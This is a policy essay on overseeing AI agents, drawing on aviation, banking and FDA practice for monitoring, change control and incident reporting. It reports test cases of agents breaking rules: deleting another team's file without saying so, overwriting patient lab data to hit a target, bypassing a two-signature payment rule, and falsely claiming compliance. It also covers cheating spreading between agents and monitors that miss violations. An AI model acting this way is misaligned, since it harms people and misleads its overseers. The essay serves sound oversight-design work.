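Airlines monitor their flights mainly to learn from them. A recorder on the aircraft stores measurements such as speed, height and engine power. The airline's software later compares each flight with set limits and might flag, for example, an aircraft that was still descending at more than 1,000 feet a minute close to the runway. European rules require this flight data monitoring for aeroplanes above 27 tonnes, and it must be non-punitive. In the United States it is voluntary, and the FAA has promised not to use data from approved programmes for enforcement, except in cases of crime or deliberate wrongdoing. Many airlines let only one trusted person, often a pilot, look up who was flying.

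Because the software covers all flights, it can reveal rules that crews routinely break. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for instance if the aircraft is too fast or too high. In 2017 the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, reported that about 3 to 4 per cent of approaches were unstable and that crews landed anyway about 97 per cent of the time. The foundation recommended changing the rules as well as training pilots to follow them.

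A false alert does less harm in this system than in a bank, since it accuses nobody. Developers could copy the approach for events that ordinary software can count. They could record how often an agent in each session was refused permission, tried to reach a blocked address or accessed the logging settings. A rise after a new model version would be worth investigating even if no single session looked serious. These counts are easy to collect, but a monitor has to read the session itself to find a breach like the misdirected payment to the supplier, in which every step was technically allowed.

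### Why most alerts about agents will be false

Suppose people run 10 million agent sessions a day and 100 of them contain a serious breach. A monitor catches 90 per cent of the breaches and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other sessions. It raises 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts analysts receive are real.

If b is the share of sessions with a breach, c the share of breaches that the monitor catches, and f the share of other sessions that it wrongly flags, then

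share of alerts that are real = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,090 | 90 | 0.9% |
| The monitor catches 99% of breaches | 10,099 | 99 | 1.0% |
| It wrongly flags 0.01% of other sessions | 1,090 | 90 | 8.3% |
| It wrongly flags 0.001% of other sessions | 190 | 90 | 47% |
| 1,000 sessions a day contain a breach | 10,899 | 900 | 8.3% |
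| 10 sessions a day contain a breach | 10,009 | 9 | 0.09% |
| Ten times as many sessions and breaches | 100,899 | 900 | 0.9% |

Catching 99 per cent of breaches would cut the number missed from ten a day to one but barely lengthen the analysts' queue, because their workload depends almost entirely on the false-alert rate and the number of sessions. If each alert takes ten minutes, reviewing 10,090 a day would take about 210 people working eight-hour days. After 34 days, a team that could clear only 8,000 a day would have a backlog as large as TD Bank's.

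A second screening stage reduces the work considerably. Suppose a slower, more capable monitor rereads each flagged session, keeps 90 per cent of the real alerts and lets through 1 per cent of the false ones. Analysts then receive 181 alerts a day, of which 81 are real, and four people can read them, but the system misses nine more breaches a day. The result also depends on how well the second monitor classifies sessions that the first has already misclassified. If it lets through 20 per cent of the false alerts, analysts receive about 2,080 alerts, of which only about 4 per cent are real.

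NIST, the American standards institute, used software to search old test transcripts for cheating. People then checked each case of successful cheating that the software found. NIST warns that the software may have missed others.

It is difficult to find out how many breaches a monitor misses. In the example, ten breaches a day remain among almost 10 million unflagged sessions. Analysts who read 1,000 of those sessions at random every day would expect to find about one breach every 1,000 days. A developer can learn more by planting simulated breaches. If the monitor catches 270 of 300, the estimated catch rate is 90 per cent, give or take about 3 points. However, the planted breaches have to resemble real ones, and they cannot include kinds of breach that nobody has imagined.

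The system can also respond to an alert before a person reads it. When a purchase looks unusual, card companies often message the customer to ask whether it was genuine. An agent could similarly pause and ask its user to confirm a payment to a new account. The monitor in the example would interrupt about one ordinary session in 1,000, which most users would probably tolerate. Asking the user doesn't work if the user is breaking the rule or has left the agent to work alone.

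### How often agents break rules in tests

The figure of 100 breaches in 10 million sessions is invented, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of the real rate. Tests show how agents behave when they have a reason to break a rule.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each of 20 models works through 25 scenarios, and its score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8 per cent and Gemini 4 Neon 8.0 per cent. In one case, an agent had to free space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

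With only 25 scenarios, a single scenario can have a large effect on a low score. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never in the others would also score 0.8 per cent.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models under pressure to meet a target. In one of the 40 scenarios, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. The other 25 had a laboratory result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10.0. One model treated these results as probable typing errors, without evidence, and overwrote all 25. Across the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations, while Grok 4.20 committed them in 62.8 per cent of runs. With only 40 scenarios, even a result of no violations is compatible with failure in up to 8.8 per cent of such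 scenarios.

In many workplaces, the rules an agent must follow are in a document it has to find. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with openly published weights in 97 scenarios where an agent could finish its task only by breaking such a rule. In some runs, the software told the agent to keep going and sent it back to work up to six times when it stopped. The models broke the rule in 32.2 per cent of runs without this pressure and 43.6 per cent with it. When the user stated the same rule in the instructions, the rates were 4.7 and 8.5 per cent.

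The agents had rarely overlooked the rule. In 98.3 per cent of the violations under pressure, the rule had appeared on their screen before they first used a work tool. One agent had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures and had only one. It stopped at first, but after the second reminder it used an emergency option meant for re-sending payments that a bank had returned.

| Test | Models | What tempted the agent | Share of runs with a breach |
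|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | 20 | A shortcut in an ordinary task | 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Li and colleagues | 12 | A performance target | 0% to 62.8% |
| Lee and colleagues, rule in a document, under pressure | 12 | An instruction to finish | 1.0% to 89.7% |

Like the results of Anthropic's audit, these percentages are not rates for ordinary use, as Li and colleagues state of their own benchmark. To estimate such a rate, a developer would also need to know how often the tempting situations arise. If they arose in one session in 10,000, the 10 million daily sessions would contain 1,000 of them. A model that broke the rule in 0.8 per cent of them would commit 8 breaches a day, while one that broke it in 62.8 per cent would commit 628. With the monitor described above, about 5 per cent of alerts would be real for the worse model and under 0.1 per cent for the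 better one. Analysts will therefore find it harder to stay attentive as models improve.

Instructions can reduce cheating without ending it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models cheated in 33.0 per cent of runs under ordinary instructions and in 8.5 per cent when the prompt listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. The strict prompt also changed how they cheated, as they searched the web for the answer less and probed the test system more. A monitor designed to detect the web searches could miss the probing.

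### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

An AI monitor is often a model from the same family as the agent it watches, whereas a bank's monitoring software is unlike the money launderers it is meant to catch. Developers use a model because nothing else can read millions of sessions, and they use their own because sending customers' data to a rival's model would raise privacy problems. But similar models may miss the same violations, and a model may be lenient towards models from its own family, as Anthropic found to a small degree with its graders.

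The evidence suggests that a monitor's leniency toward its own runs is a smaller problem than limited capability. Li and colleagues used four models as judges and left out each judge's verdicts on its own runs. Including them would have changed the result in 6 of 318 cases. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which detection accuracy depended on the monitor's strength relative to the agent's. A developer's newest model is therefore the hardest to monitor, since any model from another family may be weaker. Using the developer's own best model for the first stage and an outside model for the second would give some protection against both problems.

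A monitor should not rely on what an agent says about itself. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that every model it tested had tried to cheat. When it asked the models about this afterwards, they did not consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Lee and colleagues examined a sample of 178 violations and found that the agent's final report falsely claimed compliance in 60.

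The monitor also needs access to what the agent read. A developer cannot know that a particular university requires two signatures on a grant, but the rule appears in the full record of the session because the agent opened the document containing it. A monitor could use that record to detect that a payment conflicts with the rule, which it could not do from the payment command alone.

Speed is another difference. Banks usually file their reports after the money has moved, but they check names against sanctions lists before sending a payment. An agent can delete a database in seconds, so a review the next morning is of little use for irreversible actions. Developers could hold irreversible actions until the monitor has finished checking them, and review the rest later.

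Human review is already falling behind inside the laboratories. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. To read everything their agents did, staff would have to review about three days of work each day.

Breaches can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Analysts who confirm one breach should therefore look next at the agents that shared files or messages with the agent responsible, much as money-laundering investigators trace the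 accounts that dealt with a suspect.

### Coverage as a figure to report

Coverage, the share of activity that a monitor screens, limits how many breaches it can catch. If a monitor screens 8 per cent of activity and catches 90 per cent of the breaches there, it catches about 7 per cent of all breaches, assuming they are spread evenly. They may instead be concentrated in unscreened activity, because a criminal who learns which payments a bank ignores will use those, and an AI agent might similarly use an unmonitored tool.

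METR's next *Progress Report* (2026) says that developers' internal monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A coverage figure is available for one company. METR estimated that about 75 to 94 per cent of traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). That is far better than TD Bank's 8 per cent, but the wide range shows that the share is hard to measure. Monitors also may not have read all the eligible traffic.

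Regulators could require every large developer to report the share of sessions its monitor processes, separately for internal use and for each product, and to list whatever the monitor leaves out. TD Bank's inaccurate reviews are a reason to have an auditor check these reports. The auditor could compare the number of sessions the monitor processed with the total in billing or computing records, which a different department keeps, and could run marked test sessions through each product to check that they reach the monitor. Developers should also report the monitor's catch rate on planted breaches and the number of alerts still waiting for an analyst. Otherwise a company could screen everything but set the monitor to flag almost nothing, as TD Bank did with Zelle.

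### Models that run where nobody is watching

Developers cannot monitor the use of their open-weight models, because anybody with suitable hardware can download and run them privately. Users can also retrain the models or remove their safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. This matters more because open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst at following rules in Gray Swan's test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), although the closed models Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse still. Openness doesn't determine how often a model breaks rules, since the open-weight GLM 5.3 had the lowest rate of violations in Lee and colleagues' test.

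Cash poses a similar problem for banks because it can change hands without leaving a record. American law requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, so large sums are recorded when they enter the banking system. An agent running on an open-weight model likewise has to use other people's systems to do much in the world. Payment companies, email providers and cloud hosts can watch for suspicious activity on their systems, but they see only the agent's actions, not the instructions or reasoning behind them.

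Businesses that use open-weight models can do their own monitoring. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require companies that use high-risk systems to monitor how those systems work, whoever supplied the model. This duty probably would not cover a company that ran its invoice agent on an open-weight model, so the company would have to decide for itself whether to screen the agent's work. If it chose not to, its bank might be the only outsider able to notice a wrong payment.

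## Keeping an approval valid when the system changes

A test result or a monitor's catch rate describes the version of a product that somebody examined. AI developers may change their products every few weeks, sometimes without changing the name. Other industries handle this through change control, a set of rules on which changes to an approved product need a new review. Companies would put off repairs if every change needed review, but without any reviews the approval would soon describe a version that is no longer sold.

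### How drug makers sort their changes

In American drug law, the eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* sorts manufacturing changes by their potential to harm the product. An NDA is the application that a company files for a new drug.

| Potential for harm | What the company must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Get the FDA's approval before selling the changed drug | A new sterilisation method; a different formula |
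| Moderate | Notify the FDA and wait 30 days | New packaging that does not affect quality |
| Moderate, in categories the FDA has singled out | Notify the FDA and start selling at once | An extra quality test; a stronger warning on the label |
| Minimal | Describe the change in the next annual report | A replacement machine of the same design; less colouring |

The company classifies the change first, and it must assess the effects of any manufacturing change before selling the drug. During the 30-day waiting period, the FDA can decide that the change needs prior approval after all. Companies can make changes that add protection quickly, so they don't have to wait for permission to warn patients. A drug with a different active ingredient needs a new application.

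A company can also ask the FDA to approve, in advance, its plan for testing a particular kind of change. If the FDA accepts the tests and the pass marks, it may let the company report that kind of change in a lower class.

This sorting works because chemists know which production steps affect which properties of the drug. AI developers know much less about the effects of retraining. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code. A regulator therefore couldn't safely put a retraining in the lowest class just because it was small or concerned a single subject. Changes to the ordinary software around a model are easier to classify. Lowering an agent's spending limit, for example, resembles strengthening a warning label.

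### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Makers of medical devices that use AI often want to retrain them as new data arrive. Since December 2022, American law has explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their impact. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without another application.

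Suppose a program looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow the maker to retrain it for two more brands of scanner and release the new version if it finds at least 92 per cent of the bleeds in 1,000 scans kept out of training. If the new version found only 91 per cent, the maker could not release it under the plan. A version that also looked for tumours would fall outside the plan however well it scored, because it would have a new intended use. The FDA's guidance has a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

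The 2022 law also guards against gradual drift. Makers bring most AI devices to market by showing that they are equivalent to a device already on sale. The law requires them to compare the new device with the older one as the FDA originally authorised it, without any changes made later under a plan.

There is little evidence yet on how well the plans work. The FDA accepted one as early as February 2020, for Caption Guidance, which helps nurses take ultrasound images of the heart. By 2025 the agency had listed more than 1,000 AI devices, but only a small minority had a plan. Makers document the changes in their own quality records, so outsiders cannot easily count the changes or find out whether any went wrong.

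This kind of plan suits a product with one job and a measurable result, such as the invoice agent from the earlier sections. A general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to set a pass mark for each.

### Model risk management in banks

Banks use statistical models to price loans, detect fraud and estimate losses. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published SR 11-7, guidance on controlling these models. Banks were expected to keep an inventory of their models and have people independent of the developers validate each one. These validators were to check the model's theory and data, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. Banks were also expected to review every model at least once a year and validate material changes.

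JPMorgan had such a process, and it still approved a bad change. In January 2012 its Chief Investment Office adopted a new model of value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. The office's reported risk fell from $132 million to $66 million. Part of the calculation ran in spreadsheets, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result. The bank's model reviewers had approved the model while the office was exceeding its risk limits and wanted relief. The office's trades eventually lost about $6.2 billion. Changes that make a problem disappear from the reports need especially careful review.

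The agencies replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough independence and standing to force a change, but it sets no annual schedule and calls the inventory "common industry practice". It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

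The new guidance also excludes generative AI and agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks must decide for themselves how to control them. In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for these systems. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no requirements, though a bank "may" reassess each use before it starts and after a material change. American banks therefore have detailed advice on changing a credit-scoring formula but only optional suggestions on changing an agent that makes payments.

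A bank that rents a model also has difficulty finding out when the model has changed. Many developers let business customers choose a dated version that should stay the same until the developer retires it. A bank could require such a version in its contract, along with advance notice of changes to filters and other software around the model.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

In 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, nearly collapsed because it installed an update on only seven of its eight servers. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

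In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. The code counted the shares traded for each customer's order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight's programmers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. They reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on old code called Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

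From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not usually read such messages, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, orders carrying the flag started the old Power Peg code on the eighth server. Because the code had no working counter, it kept trading after each order was complete. Engineers looking for the fault then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was correctly installed, which started the old code there too.

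In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It lost more than $460 million and merged with a rival the following year. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million and criticised its control reviews, in which Knight had largely listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what might malfunction.

Any earlier test of Power Peg stopped being valid in 2005, when Knight moved the counter, but the firm had no record linking the test to the counter. An automatic comparison of the files on the eight servers would have found the missing update before trading began.

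### What can change under the same name

Parts of an AI product other than the model can change, including the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, and the filters that block some requests and answers. Developers can also store the model's weights with fewer digits to save money, or use a router that sends easy questions to a cheaper model.

OpenAI changed the weights of GPT-4o in April 2025 without changing its name. The new version flattered users and endorsed harmful ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The results of its automated tests and a trial with some users had looked good, although a few expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

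For 16 hours in July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler. The company blamed outdated code, much like Knight's, in the software around the model, and said the fault was independent of the model.

In August 2025, Anthropic mistakenly sent some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first, but a routine adjustment later in the month raised the share to 16 per cent in the worst hour. Also that month, a mismatch in numerical precision sometimes caused the system to discard the most probable next word. Anthropic's evaluations did not reveal the decline in quality that users were reporting.

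| What changes | What an outsider can detect without the developer's help |
|---|---|
| Weights | A broad retraining, by comparing many answers; a narrow one only with questions on the affected subject |
| System prompt | A change in tone or refusals; sometimes the text itself, if the model repeats it |
| Tools | Any tool the customer connects; a tool run by the developer only if an answer gives it away |
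| Safety filters | A different refusal rate on a fixed set of requests, though sending dangerous requests may get the tester's account closed |
| Numerical precision | Coarse rounding, with many samples; fine rounding often not at all |
| Routing between models | A switch that affects everybody; rarely one that affects few users or spares the tester |

Even when outsiders detect a change, they usually can't tell which part of the system caused it. An auditor inside the company can compare the hashes of the files and settings in use with those of the tested version, as Knight should have done.

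### Testing whether an interface still serves the same model

Comparing one new answer with one old answer doesn't show whether a system has changed, because models choose their words partly at random. Answers can vary even with this randomness switched off. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times with it off and got 80 different answers. The answers differed because servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the group slightly alters the rounding in the model's calculations.

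In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford University tested whole sets of answers instead. The tester collects set A from the approved model and set B from the interface, using the same prompts. A program scores the similarity of each pair of answers and calculates

D = S(A,A) + S(B,B) − 2 × S(A,B)

where S is the average similarity within one set or between the two. Suppose the approved model answers "yes" to a question 70 per cent of the time, the interface says "yes" 50 per cent of the time, and a pair scores 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. Then D is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. For identical models it would be zero, apart from chance. To allow for chance, the program mixes the answers, splits them at random many times and recalculates D. If the original D is larger than 95 per cent of the random ones, the tester concludes that the models differ.

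With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77 per cent across various changes. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta released. The method also works for closed models if the auditor saves a set of answers on the day of the audit.

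Rare substitutions are much harder to find. If a share e of requests goes to another model, D shrinks to e² times its full size, so the tester needs roughly 1/e² times as many answers. For Anthropic's routing fault, that means about 39 times as many in the worst hour and 15,600 times as many at the start. A tester who runs the test daily at the 5 per cent level should also expect about 18 false alarms a year. A dishonest company could send the auditor's requests to the approved model and everybody else's to a cheaper one, as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in emissions tests. Auditors should therefore collect answers through ordinary customers' accounts.

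### Proving which model produced an answer

An outsider can use a cryptographic proof to check that the model version recorded in a log is correct. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code tied to one specific set of weights that doesn't reveal them. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof for a given answer, which lets anyone verify, without seeing the weights, that the committed weights produced it.

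Generating one of these proofs takes far longer than generating the answer itself. In 2024 zkLLM, a system from the University of Waterloo, needed up to 15 minutes on one chip to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, although checking the proof took only seconds. If the chip costs $2 an hour to rent, that is about 50 cents a proof. At that price, proving all of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily answers would cost $1.25 billion a day, and larger models would cost more. Faster methods have followed, but proving every answer from a frontier model remains impractical.

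Spot checks would be much cheaper. An inspector could pick 1,000 of the day's answers at random, after the developer had sent them, and demand proofs for them at a total cost of about $500. If all 1,000 passed, the inspector could be about 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that less than 0.3 per cent of the day's answers came from other models. The proofs would not cover the system prompt unless the inspector included it in the calculation, and they would not show whether the committed model was safe.

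Confidential computing adds even less overhead. A special chip signs a statement identifying the software it is running. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100, the slowdown was less than 7 per cent for most typical queries. But in October 2025 researchers extracted the signing keys from Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing under $1,000, and used them to undermine Nvidia's system as well. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a developer with its own data centre has. Signed statements are therefore more reliable for ruling out careless mistakes than deliberate fraud, unless another company controls the building.

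### When audit findings should lapse

The EU's Code of Practice lets developers do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. For example, they don't have to bring in outside evaluators. A model qualifies only if it scores at most negligibly higher than the reference on quick capability benchmarks, and the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the risk in question and knows of no other difference likely to increase that risk.

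The reference must normally have gone through the Code's full assessment, which prevents a series of small steps from adding up. If each of five updates scored one point higher than the last, each might look similar to its predecessor, but the fifth would be five points above the reference. A model that was on sale before the Code's publication can also serve as a reference, even though nobody assessed it under the Code. The comparison also relies heavily on capability scores, which would not reveal a fault like GPT-4o's flattery.

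Developers who sign the Code must update their report to the AI Office when a model's abilities or tools change materially. If the change is deliberate, they must update the report before releasing it. California's SB 53 requires a new public report for a "substantially modified" model but does not define the phrase. It is also unclear when modifying another developer's model to build a product brings a company under the AI Act's duties, according to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026).

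Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want a finding to lapse automatically when one of its key stated assumptions fails. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as governance, do an extra review after a major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor the interface and its settings continuously.

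An approval can expire automatically only if the auditor learns that the system has changed, and the developer always knows first. The audit contract should therefore require the developer to report every change to a listed part, with regular hashes of the files in use to back up the reports. Each finding should name the parts it depends on, so that a change cancels only the findings it affects. If every update cancelled the whole audit, customers would soon ignore the expiry notices.

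### An agent gains a web browser

Suppose an auditor has approved the invoice agent, and the company then gives it a web browser so it can check suppliers' details. The findings below are invented.

| Earlier finding | What it depends on | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the same weights as the tested version | The weights | Survives |
| Ordinary software blocks payments above €10,000 | The agent having no other way to pay | Survives only if the browser cannot reach banks or payment sites |
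| No payment went to an unapproved account in 3,000 test sessions | The model, its instructions, its tools and what it reads | Lapses |
| The log records every action | Every tool writing to the log | Lapses until the browser does so |
| The monitor catches 90 per cent of planted breaches | The monitor seeing what the agent sees | Lapses for sessions that use the browser; the rest need a spot check |
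| A person approves every change to the logging code | The company's procedures | Survives |

The third finding lapses even though the model is the same. A fraudster could email a new account number with a link to a fake copy of the supplier's website that confirms it. The agent might follow the link, find that the two numbers match, and pay. Tests of the email tool alone or the browser alone would miss this. Davis and colleagues stress that finding faults between components requires testing the whole system. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose updated control software went into service without adequate review.

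Adding a sixth tool to an agent with five raises the number of possible tool pairs from 10 to 15. The tester should write new scenarios for the five added pairs, starting with email and the browser. The tester should also rerun the original 3,000 sessions, because the browser's description is now always part of the model's input and could alter its behaviour even in sessions where the agent never opens a page.

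How much outside review the change needs depends on what the browser lets the agent do. The OCC (2026) notes that a simple rules-based agent able to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. The company and its auditor could agree in advance that the agent may read the official company register once it has passed the new tests. The company should wait for the auditor's approval before giving the agent a browser that can fill in forms on any website.

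## Reporting incidents and near misses

A company can tell its auditor in advance that it will give its invoice agent a browser, but it can't give advance notice of an unexpected failure. The people who see a failure first often have reasons to keep quiet, but regulators still want to hear about it. They also want to hear about near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, because the same fault may cause an accident next time.

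### How aviation persuades pilots to report their mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's pilots.

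The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA therefore handed the programme to NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, and now receives roughly 100,000 a year.

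The reporter's name goes on a strip at the top of the form. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter with questions. They then date-stamp the strip and send it back to the reporter. They remove identifying details from the report before adding it to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA without naming the reporter.

The stamped strip protects a pilot from a fine or a suspended licence under certain conditions. The pilot must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and must not have involved a crime or an accident or shown that the pilot was unfit to fly. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

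Suppose a pilot climbs to 11,000 feet after a controller cleared the aircraft only to 10,000. The FAA cannot use the pilot's ASRS report as evidence, but it can prove the mistake from radar data and enter a violation on the pilot's record. However, the FAA imposes no penalty if the pilot meets the conditions.

ASRS cannot measure how common a mistake is, because people choose whether to report and NASA does not verify most of what they write. Warnings also help prevent accidents only if somebody acts on them. In November 2018, after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, a captain told ASRS that the aircraft's manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The FAA grounded the aircraft four months later, after the second crash.

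### Investigation without blame

Airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of any accident, and of listed serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failed flight control, even if nobody was hurt. The board decides what to investigate and can subpoena records.

The board brings in engineers from the manufacturer and the airline because they know the aircraft best, but it excludes the companies' lawyers and insurers and writes the conclusions itself. Participating companies may not publish their own version of events during the investigation. In April 2018 the board removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal car crash in California because the company had released information about it.

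Under the international rules for air accidents, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, although the parties can use its investigators' factual findings. Companies can still be penalized for wrongdoing. After a separate investigation by prosecutors, Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge over the 737 MAX.

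### How drug regulators look for side effects

An American drug company has 15 days to tell the FDA about any side effect that is both serious and missing from the drug's label. It must report even if it hasn't established that the drug was the cause. Doctors and patients can report side effects too, but they don't have to.

The FDA receives about 2 million reports a year, so its staff use statistics to decide which to examine first. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

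PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to a particular side effect, and b is the number of other reports about the drug. The letters c and d are the same two counts for all other drugs. If 20 of 400 reports about a new drug mention liver failure, compared with 1 per cent of reports about other drugs, the ratio is 5. Analysts often look more closely when the ratio is at least 2 and there are at least three cases. The ratio may be high only because a news story prompted more people to report.

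Most side effects are never reported to the regulator. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reports with an independent count of cases. In the median study, 94 per cent of cases went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent. The median was only slightly lower, at 85 per cent, in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs.

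These figures make it hard to estimate the number of cases from the number of reports. At the median rate, 60 reports imply 1,000 cases. At the two ends of the middle range, they imply about 330 or 3,000.

Regulators have since made reporting easier. The European Union has given patients in every member state a way to report directly since 2012, and it marks newer medicines with a black triangle to encourage reports. In a Portuguese trial, teaching doctors about reporting raised their reporting rate about tenfold, with the largest effect in the first four months. Reports to the FDA have risen fourfold since 2006, when it received fewer than half a million, but this does not show that a larger share of cases is reaching the agency.

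The most important change was a system that does not depend on anyone filing a report. In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to build the system, now called Sentinel, which searches insurance claims and medical records covering more than 100 million people. Researchers can use it to count liver failures among all the patients in those records who took a drug, including patients whose doctors never suspected a connection.

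### What AI developers must report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, recommended this kind of reporting system for AI. SB 53 then created one for "critical safety incidents", and New York and the EU have their own rules.

| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, the police or another suitable authority |
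| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | 72 hours, on "reasonable belief" | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
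| EU Code of Practice | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | As for the most powerful models | Up to 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | National authorities |

Most of these rules apply only after serious harm. California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk is especially demanding, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. An airline, by contrast, has to report an in-flight fire even if the crew puts it out.

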